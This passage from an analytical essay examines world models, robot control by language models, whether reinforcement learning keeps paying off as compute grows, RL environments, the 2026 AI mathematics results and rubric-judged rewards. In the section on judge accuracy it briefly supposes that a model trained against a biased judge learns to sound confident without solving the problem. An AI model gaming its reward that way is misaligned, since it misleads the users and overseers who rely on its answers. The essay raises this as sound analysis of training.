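They also fine-tuned Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images, to imitate the same players. It made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games, although its pretraining had used much more compute and data than the world model's. Even before RL, imitation worked better when it started from the world model than from Gemma. This is some of the best evidence for world models, because it suggests that predicting video teaches things about acting that general pretraining misses. The comparison isn't perfectly even, though, because the world model trained on all the recordings, while the Gemma agent trained only on the parts relevant to the tasks.

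Dreamer 4 supports only part of LeCun's case, because it relies on RL and its world model is generative. People playing inside the world model completed 14 of 16 building and exploring tasks, compared with five in the best earlier model. But Dreamer 4's memory lasts only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

Dreamer 4 uses its model's predictions to train a policy, which is Precup's second kind of planning, and doesn't search when it plays. Like V-JEPA 2, it needed people to divide the long task into short ones, here a fixed list of subtasks leading to the diamond. Sutton's OaK is meant to solve this problem by having the system choose its own subgoals.

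Another Dreamer 4 result matters more for the future. When the researchers gave the world model the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the effects of actions almost as well as when it had the actions for every hour. If that holds outside Minecraft, a world model could learn mostly from ordinary video, which is plentiful, and need only a little expensive robot data.

### AMI Labs

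LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Transformer notes that the company raised this money without any plans to generate revenue. The company wants to extend planning beyond physical tasks to goals like entering a new market, which a planner would have to break down into smaller and smaller steps.

Progress is hard to judge from outside. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but showed that current models are still brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September Michael Rabbat, the company's head of world models, who helped develop V-JEPA 2, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. The company has explored partnerships in manufacturing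 and biomedicine.

The chief executive of another world-model company, Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which would put them about where language models were in 2019. These models also need first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much scarcer than text, so startups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

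### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Byrnes, who argues that language models get most of their ability from imitation, also expects something else to overtake them. Byrnes proposes brain-like AI, a form of model-based RL with an actor and a critic. The system learns a world model by predicting what it will sense next. The actor uses this model to form a plan, such as walking to the kitchen, and the critic, a learned value function, estimates how much reward would follow. If the estimate is low, the actor tries a different plan. Real rewards, which play the role of pleasure and pain, then correct the critic. LeCun's 2022 design also has an actor and a critic, but Byrnes gives reward a much larger role.

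In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that the human brain proves a much better learning algorithm exists. He describes the cortex as a roughly uniform learning system that starts with random connections. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome and has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, so brain-like AI could arrive suddenly once someone finds that core.

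Byrnes thinks the missing core is what lets people figure out unfamiliar things for themselves. A person given a new kind of remote-controlled robot experiments and gets better at operating it within hours, without anyone having to run a research project first. Byrnes expects that even with more RL and better tools, language models will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

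The brain shows that some algorithm can do these things, but not that language models can't, a belief Byrnes states in the essay without arguing for it. Nobody knows how the cortex works, as Byrnes points out, so there is no complete design to build and test. Byrnes considers the objection that someone would have found such a powerful algorithm by now, and answers that some simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, take a surprisingly long time to find. That is a fair answer, but it gives no reason to expect the discovery soon.

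### Robots run by general models

Robot control is a good test of both LeCun's and Byrnes's views because it requires predicting physical consequences and adapting to an unfamiliar body. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 test episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

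This counts against Byrnes's claim, at least in its simple form, because a general model worked out how to use a body after a few tries, with no change to its weights. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

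Real robots are improving quickly too. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a pair of real arms in 30 trials of each of 16 tasks. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to QbitAI's (量子位) *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier trials. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks language models first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots, although most of the real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

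In October, specialized systems were still better at some physical skills. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, four general models beat a dedicated robot policy at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to it at tasks such as opening doors and pouring (Xinzhiyuan (新智元), in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*). One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to use the handles, then lifted it easily. Since a one-sentence instruction was enough, the model already had the skill, although LeCun could reasonably call its failure to use the handles unprompted a lack of physical common sense.

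The best recent result in factories comes from Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model that turns images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduces it as Google DeepMind's most capable model of this kind. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with 96% success. ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), points out that DeepMind didn't disclose the number or length of the trials.

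### The training behind the robots

Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands in the Mercedes trial while a separate reasoning model kept track of the workflow. Developers usually build a model that moves a robot by fine-tuning one pretrained on images and text to imitate recorded movements, as Hafner and colleagues did with Gemma 3. At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, a person operates the robot through a task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. If DeepMind used the same method, the 96% result came more from imitation than from RL or a separate world model.

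GPT-6.2 Astra was trained with pretraining and RL, but OpenAI hasn't said how much either contributed to its skill with robots. Some of that skill may also lie outside the language model. In tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. A successful robot may therefore combine a controller trained by RL to keep its balance, one trained by imitation to move its hands, and a language model to plan. A single success rate doesn't measure how much each contributed.

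These results weaken the claim that language models are a dead end for physical work, but they don't rule out LeCun's method. V-JEPA 2 is much smaller than GPT-6.2 Astra, and nobody has tested a planner like it at a similar scale. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that general models are also slow, because an agent has to think between commands and often send them over the internet. A model that quickly predicts the physical effects of actions would help most with tasks like laundry, where the cloth changes shape with every touch and a robot can't stop to think after each one.

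## Whether reinforcement learning keeps paying off as computing power grows

The four views imply different results if developers use ten or a hundred times more compute for RL. If each tenfold increase keeps adding a similar amount of ability at a price companies can afford, RL could become the main source of models' abilities, even if it isn't yet. If the gains soon fade, RL will remain a finishing stage after pretraining. Agents that learn only from experience depend even more on continued gains, because they have no pretraining to build on.

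The gains since o1 don't show whether reinforcement learning will keep improving models as computing power grows. It started with such a small share of training compute that developers could increase it tenfold several times at almost no extra cost. They can't keep doing so indefinitely, because each increase makes reinforcement learning a larger part of the total.

### Reading OpenAI's charts

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition against the compute used for RL training. The other plots the score against inference compute, the compute the model uses to answer, which grows mainly because the model writes a longer chain of thought. Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, and every tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points to the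 score.

With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore adds about half as much to the score, so going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

The 10,000 is a round number. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold steps is 16.5 points per step. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 steps, or about 4,300 times more RL. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over four steps, and at that rate the same 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times more. Small errors in reading a slope cause large errors in the multiplier, but both figures are far above 100.

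Ord finds the same pattern between models. OpenAI used ten times as much RL to train o3 as o1, and o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. This fits the pattern because half of a tenfold increase, on a logarithmic scale, is √10, or about 3.2. GPT-5 has a similar threefold advantage over o3 in token use on two other benchmarks. This is weaker support because Ord doesn't know how much RL OpenAI used to train GPT-5, and only notes that another tenfold increase would explain the result.

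### Better training and longer thinking

RL improves a model's answers at a given length and teaches the model to make good use of a much longer chain of thought. To separate the two effects, Ord compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier Sonnet that it was probably built on. He draws a line through the newer model's scores at different lengths and measures how far the earlier model's score falls below that line. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the gap was 6 points. Letting the newer model think up to 30 times longer added another 28 points, or 82% of the total improvement. On a set of AIME-style problems, the gain was 4 points at the same length and another 45 from longer thinking.

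Some of those 28 points are also due to RL, since the earlier model probably couldn't have done much with 30 times as many tokens. But separating the gains from training and from longer thinking still matters a lot for cost, because a company pays for training once and for longer thinking every time someone uses the model.

Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and RL costs 1. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. By Ord's estimate, the company could get the same improvement by letting the model think three times as long, but that would triple the cost of every answer, so RL is clearly the better choice. Now suppose RL already costs as much as pretraining, as xAI indicated for Grok 4. Increasing RL tenfold then raises the total from 200 to 1,100, 5.5 times as much, and another tenfold increase raises it to 10,100, more than nine times as much.

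Ord then estimates what it would take for RL to match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each such jump took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that this increase has the same effect as about 1,000 times more inference compute, which is equivalent to 1,000,000 times more RL on Ord's ratio. Starting from Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of xAI's 200,000 chips with five new data centres as large as the existing one, and using five years of the world's electricity. In the November 2025 version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expects perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from 10 or 100 times more RL, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

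The million is much less certain than the 10,000 because it comes from multiplying several rough estimates together. If RL needed 1.5 tenfold steps for each tenfold step in inference, instead of two, the answer would be about 32,000, which is still forbiddingly large.

### Thin data and falling prices

In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking often seems a more efficient use of compute when the model can already do the task that way. But it argues that RL also lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking, including many of the long software tasks used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The gain from RL on those tasks therefore can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of thinking time. Epoch AI adds that harder tasks often need more steps anyway, which accounts for some of the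 extra length.

Its main objection to the 10,000 figure is that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axis had no numbers. Ord's November version partly answers this by using a later copy of the o1 charts in which OpenAI labels the relative compute. There are still only a few points, and all of them come from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

RL has probably also become more efficient since o3. Epoch AI points to a chart in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), where an improved recipe gains more than twice as much from each increase in compute as DeepSeek's version of GRPO does. If the same were true at OpenAI's scale, increasing RL compute would help about as much as increasing thinking time by the same factor, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100. The experiments used far less compute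 than o3, so the result may not hold at that scale. Still, OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

Epoch AI argues that the cost of any particular ability falls fast. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI acknowledges that this trend may overstate the abilities of small models that do well on benchmarks but are brittle elsewhere.

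This is a good answer to the worry that reasoning models will stay expensive to use. It is less relevant to whether more RL will keep producing new abilities, because an existing ability can get cheaper without the best models improving. But cheaper answers also make RL cheaper, because a model generates its attempts during RL in much the same way as it answers users.

RL can also shorten thinking. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training the Muse Spark model with rewards for correct answers and penalties for long thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then scored even higher by lengthening its solutions again. Ord's split between training and thinking time therefore depends partly on what the developer rewards.

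### A curve with a ceiling

A straight line can't continue for ever on a test with a maximum score. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) to find a curve that predicts where progress will level off. They fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

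Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 2,000 GPU-hours and B at 1. It reaches 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 6,000, 56% after 18,000 and 58.6% after 54,000. Each further tripling of compute adds less, with gains of 10 points, then 6, then 2.6.

The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. The curve the team fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. A developer can therefore compare two recipes in short runs and choose the one with the better long-term forecast, which is sometimes the one that improves more slowly at first.

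| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A larger model | higher ceiling |
| Longer attempts (from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | higher ceiling, slower start |
| More problems in each update | higher ceiling, slower start |
| A different rule for limiting each update | higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | higher ceiling (from 52% to 61%) |
| Generating attempts without waiting for each update to finish | faster, similar ceiling |
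| A different way of scaling advantages | little effect on either |

The effects of these changes overlap. When the researchers started from their best recipe and undid one algorithmic choice at a time, the performance ceiling hardly changed, even when they went back to less precise arithmetic. Undoing the choices mainly slowed learning.

The ceiling applies to one model trained with RL on one set of problems, not to RL in general. The main experiments used about 53,000 problems, and the researchers measured the ceiling on similar problems that they had held out of training. Their larger model, a version of Llama 4, passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. Pretraining a bigger model is therefore one way to keep gaining from RL, which makes it hard to treat pretraining and RL as competitors.

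### Line or plateau?

Ord's straight line and Khatri's curve diverge in the long run but are hard to tell apart early on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and found that both described its progress almost equally well. When they continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts also worked less well for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

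If doubling compute can lead to opposite conclusions for two versions of the same model, a forecast that extends a line by a factor of a million deserves little confidence. The forecast could be wrong in either direction, and a plateau would make RL's prospects even worse than Ord thinks. Meta reports smooth, straight-line gains for Muse Spark, including on tasks that weren't in training, but its announcement measures RL in steps and gives no absolute compute figures, so the curves don't show how close the model is to a plateau.

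One way to use more compute is to make more attempts at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested this in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best number of attempts rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. In one setting it levelled off at 512, although they tried up to 2,048. On easy problems, extra attempts made the model more reliable, and on hard ones they helped it find rare successes. The researchers expect such a limit whenever the model and the problems stay the same, just as enlarging a network eventually stops helping without new data.

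RL produces larger gains when the base model is stronger. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study pretraining and post-training because they could repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then applied RL on chess puzzles. Models that had seen more games improved faster during RL. The best share of compute for RL also changed as total compute grew, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. At first, additional compute helped more in pretraining than in RL, but the gains from pretraining shrank and RL became the better use of it.

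This result partly supports both sides. It suggests that RL's share of training should keep rising, as those who expect RL's return predict, but also that RL's gains depend on the pretraining that comes before it. Chess puzzles are a narrow test, but a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics also gained faster from RL after longer pretraining. More RL barely improved pass@16, except in the smallest model.

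Agents that start from random weights can also improve predictably, at least in games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) ranked agents in two video games by comparing their results on the same levels and giving them Elo scores, the system used for chess players. In Craftax, a survival game, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute would therefore win about 78% of comparisons. Small experiments predicted results with up to 100 times more compute, and the largest run set a record of 54% on the Craftax benchmark.

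This is encouraging for Silver and Sutton, but the record run used only about a millionth of the compute used to pretrain a leading language model. The best network size in Craftax also did not grow steadily with compute, so the Google DeepMind researchers argue that no such law will hold for every environment.

### Longer attempts and idle chips

As tasks get longer, each attempt uses more compute, so the same amount of compute allows fewer attempts. Keeping the chips busy also becomes harder. Suppose a developer runs 64 attempts in parallel, and 63 take 10 minutes while one takes an hour. If the others have to wait for the last one, the chips do 690 minutes of work in 3,840 minutes of available time, or 18%.

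Developers reduce the waste by continuing training before the slowest attempts finish. The chips that generate attempts receive the new weights partway through an answer and continue generating it. Kourabi and Patel report that this can double the number of updates in a given time. But the model then learns from text that slightly older versions of it generated. Khatri and colleagues found that this did no harm within limits, and got the best results when training could run up to eight updates ahead of generation.

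This removes the waiting but doesn't shorten the tasks. Faster chips also can't speed up the slow real-world rewards that Silver and Sutton's agents would need. Developers can reward intermediate steps, but someone then has to decide which steps are good.

### The supply of environments

Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, whereas developers have to build most RL tasks themselves. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen et al., 2026) compared which kinds of new data help agents most. In its main experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, doubling the number of environments removed about 25% of the error that more environments could remove. The equivalent figures were about 16% for doubling the number of tasks and about 7% for doubling the attempts at each task. The order was the same in all 21 settings tested.

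"Environment" has a broad meaning here. In that experiment, the environments differed in details such as how the agent's tools worked. In other domains, the biggest gains came from new settings, such as an app or code repository the agent had not seen, while new problems in a familiar setting helped very little. In one comparison, two training runs used the same compute but divided it differently among environments, tasks and attempts, and their success rates differed by 14 percentage points. An RL curve may therefore flatten only because the model has run out of new environments to train in.

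By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies selling environments. These now include copies of websites and of office software such as Slack and Salesforce. Building one for a specialized field also takes doctors, lawyers or accountants to write the tasks and explain what a good answer looks like. Shao (2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*) reports that Halluminate, which has nine employees, sells finance environments to four leading American laboratories and says its annualized revenue is in the mid-eight figures, very roughly $50 million. That suggests good environments are scarce. Investors are funding more suppliers, such as Plato, a startup that builds simulated jobs for agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

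Estimates of total spending on reinforcement learning environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to Epoch AI. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the venture capital firm Wing estimates that Anthropic spends only tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use suppliers, and expects that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The two figures cover different things, and the larger one was only a plan. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, so it could afford even the larger sum.

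Environments also get cheaper relative to compute as attempts get longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attempt at a long programming task costs $1 and a developer makes 64 attempts in each of five training runs. The task then uses $320 of compute. Paying someone $300 to write it roughly doubles the total cost, which is acceptable if the task teaches the model something new. In software, then, the cost of environments seems more likely to slow RL than to stop it.

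Laboratory science is much harder. Kourabi and Patel note that a single biology experiment can take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At $500 each, one group of 64 attempts would cost $32,000. Periodic Labs, a startup that wants to train an AI scientist on its own experiments, plans to test ideas in increasingly realistic simulators before trying them in the laboratory. This saves money, but the agent can learn only what the simulator models correctly, which is the problem Sutton and Javed raised.

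## Whether the gains reach tasks without checkable answers

RL needs a score for every attempt. A $500 biology experiment is expensive, but it can provide one. Much of the work people want from AI has no such test. No program can determine whether a history book is good or a business plan is wise. Outside mathematics and software, RL's gains therefore depend on how well developers can compensate for the lack of a test.

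### What makes a task checkable

Scores also have to be accurate. In an invented example, a model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, and an automatic judge accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so about five-sixths of the attempts that training reinforces are wrong. On an easier problem that the model solves half the time, the same judge accepts 5,000 correct answers and 250 wrong ones. An unreliable judge therefore does the most damage on the hardest tasks, where developers most want progress.

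If the judge's mistakes are random, training can still work, because a correct attempt remains 20 times more likely to earn the reward than a wrong one. Systematic mistakes are worse, because if the judge accepts wrong answers whenever they sound confident, the model will probably learn to sound confident long before it learns to solve the problem.

Tasks differ greatly in how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can judge an attempt.

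| Task | How to judge an attempt | Time needed | What the judge can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | run a proof checker | seconds to hours | a formal statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
| Mathematics problem with a known answer | compare the answers | under a second | bad reasoning that reaches the right number |
| Software change | run tests | seconds to hours | anything nobody wrote a test for |
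| Proof in ordinary language | have experts read it | weeks to years | subtle gaps |
| Medical advice | ask a doctor or another model | seconds to minutes | whether the patient gets better |
| Business plan | carry it out | years | whether the plan or luck caused the result |

Formal proofs are by far the best case for checking answers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, the proof language that AlphaProof used. One independent checker verified all of it in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Checkers can have bugs, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes aTime in 2026 when many were found because AI models had become very good at finding them. Lean's developers and users responded by building more checkers. There are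 now 36, and some have been formally proved correct.

A business plan is close to the worst case for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The method compares several attempts from the same starting point, and nobody can start the same company several times to compare the plans.

Tasks can also become easier to check, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes for ordinary mathematical proofs. Translating a proof into the formal language Lean used to take experts a long time, and AI translations were unreliable. A Meta paper from May 2026 that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. A model that can translate its own arguments into Lean can also check them without waiting for an expert. But people had spent years building Lean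 for mathematics, and business and medicine have nothing like it.

### The mathematics results of 2026

The strongest evidence for what reasoning models can do comes from prominent open problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This matters because a program can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many cases, while a general proof has to cover infinitely many.

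OpenAI released the largest batch of AI-generated math papers on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. Errors are harder to rule out in the rest, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

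*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. That is far too little to run the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results and describes the model simply as an internal frontier model.

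Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any method for solving 3-SAT must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps, but the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that OpenAI's version came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

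In November the two companies released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but the minus signs in the determinant make a shortcut possible. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. A program could not prove this by testing possible shortcuts, however long it ran. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have Lean versions.

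The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its predicted value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on a claimed proof, with much more human involvement than in most of OpenAI's results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta*'s comparison of the two approaches, in which Alpöge gave repeated, expert guidance over months while OpenAI used single prompts.

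In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to try it. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", Alpöge writes. The proof builds on Stepanov's older proof of a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity (how many times something equals zero), which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Claude suggested replacing it with a very long chain of theta lifts, an existing construction in number theory. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis.

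### Which training stage deserves the credit

These results show that a model trained on human text can do more than repeat what people already know, since no text contained these proofs. The results also weaken Silver and Sutton's argument that AI has to leave human data behind to make discoveries, unless the models turn out to have started without human data, which is very unlikely.

Human knowledge was clearly important. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers built on it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as they could be. OpenAI's model also proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and the paper on that proof presents its main contribution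 as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the full proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

This fits the experiments on small models in which RL mainly taught a model when to use methods it already had. Sauer's trick was already in the literature, and the model's achievement was finding that it would work on two unrelated problems. But Sauer also called the solutions "deeply creative", so if RL taught the model to find such uses, it did much more than teach it when to apply known methods.

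Nobody outside the companies can tell whether it did. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they used the models in more detail than how they trained them. The most useful experiment would be to give the same 4,000 problems to OpenAI's model before RL, with the same number of tokens per problem. If the earlier model solved 300 of them, pretraining would be mostly responsible, and if it solved none, RL would look essential. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not run this test.

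Lean's role is also unclear. A company could use a proof checker like Lean to reward the model in training, to reject bad arguments while the model works on a problem, or only to certify the finished proof. Only the certificates are public. Rewarding the model in training would matter most for RL, because Lean can check a proof without anyone knowing the answer in advance. A company could then train a model on the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve, provided the model sometimes solves some of them or easier versions.

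RL with checkable rewards is still the most likely explanation for much of the recent progress. It produced the first large gains in competition mathematics, with o1 and R1-Zero, and formal proofs can provide almost unlimited rewards of the same kind. But pretraining, longer thinking and human guidance also contributed, and these results don't show how much each factor mattered.

### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

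For work without a checkable answer, developers often replace the test with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. A second language model, the judge, marks each answer against the list, and RL uses the mark as its reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI tested this on medical and scientific questions. In the simplest version,

reward = Σ wᵢ·cᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

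where cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion.

Suppose a user reports chest pain. The rubric might give a weight of 5 to advising an ambulance, 2 to asking when the pain began and 1 to avoiding jargon. An answer that advises an ambulance and avoids jargon but doesn't ask about timing scores 6/8, or 0.75. One that only avoids jargon scores 1/8, or 0.125. GRPO can learn from the difference between these scores even if no answer in the group is perfect.

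The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. The gain was only 7% on GPQA Diamond, which tests hard science questions with known answers. In the best version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one score instead of adding up separate marks.

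The larger gain warrants some caution because HealthBench, like the training, uses rubrics and a model judge. The training might have made the model better at giving medical advice, or mainly better at covering the points that rubrics tend to list. Doctors wrote the HealthBench criteria, so covering them has some value. But neither the training nor the test measured whether the advice helped patients, which is Silver and Sutton's objection to rewards from raters.

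Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tried to make the judge more reliable. Its *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a model that used rubrics to compare pairs of its own answers. Moonshot kept training this judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping it would also get better at judging subjective ones. This is a sensible use of reliable rewards, but it works only if good judgement in mathematics and code carries over to tasks like creative writing.

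### Whether practice on mathematics helps elsewhere

If training on checkable tasks made models better at everything, the lack of tests for other tasks would matter much less. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, other kinds of reasoning and ordinary tasks such as following instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics did not carry those gains over to other fields.

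The training method seems to explain much of this. In a controlled comparison, the team trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone, once with RL and once by imitating worked solutions. The RL version also improved in other fields, while the imitation version often lost general abilities. One plausible reason is that RL reinforces text the model already tends to write and so changes less of the model. This favours RL, though a model that keeps its old abilities isn't necessarily much better at open-ended work.

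Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a limit to this kind of transfer in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. They applied RL to six kinds of task with checkable answers. Mathematics, code and science improved even when the model was trained on other subjects. Logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables improved substantially only when it was trained on them directly. The researchers think this is because pretraining had covered the first three much better. If they are right, RL in one field helps in another mainly when pretraining has already covered the second field well.

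Both experiments used fairly small models and mostly measured transfer to other tasks with clear answers. Measuring transfer to writing business plans or history books would take expert judges and a lot of time. Without a quick, inexpensive test, it is hard to train models on these tasks and also hard to find out whether training on other tasks has helped.

### How large the gap is

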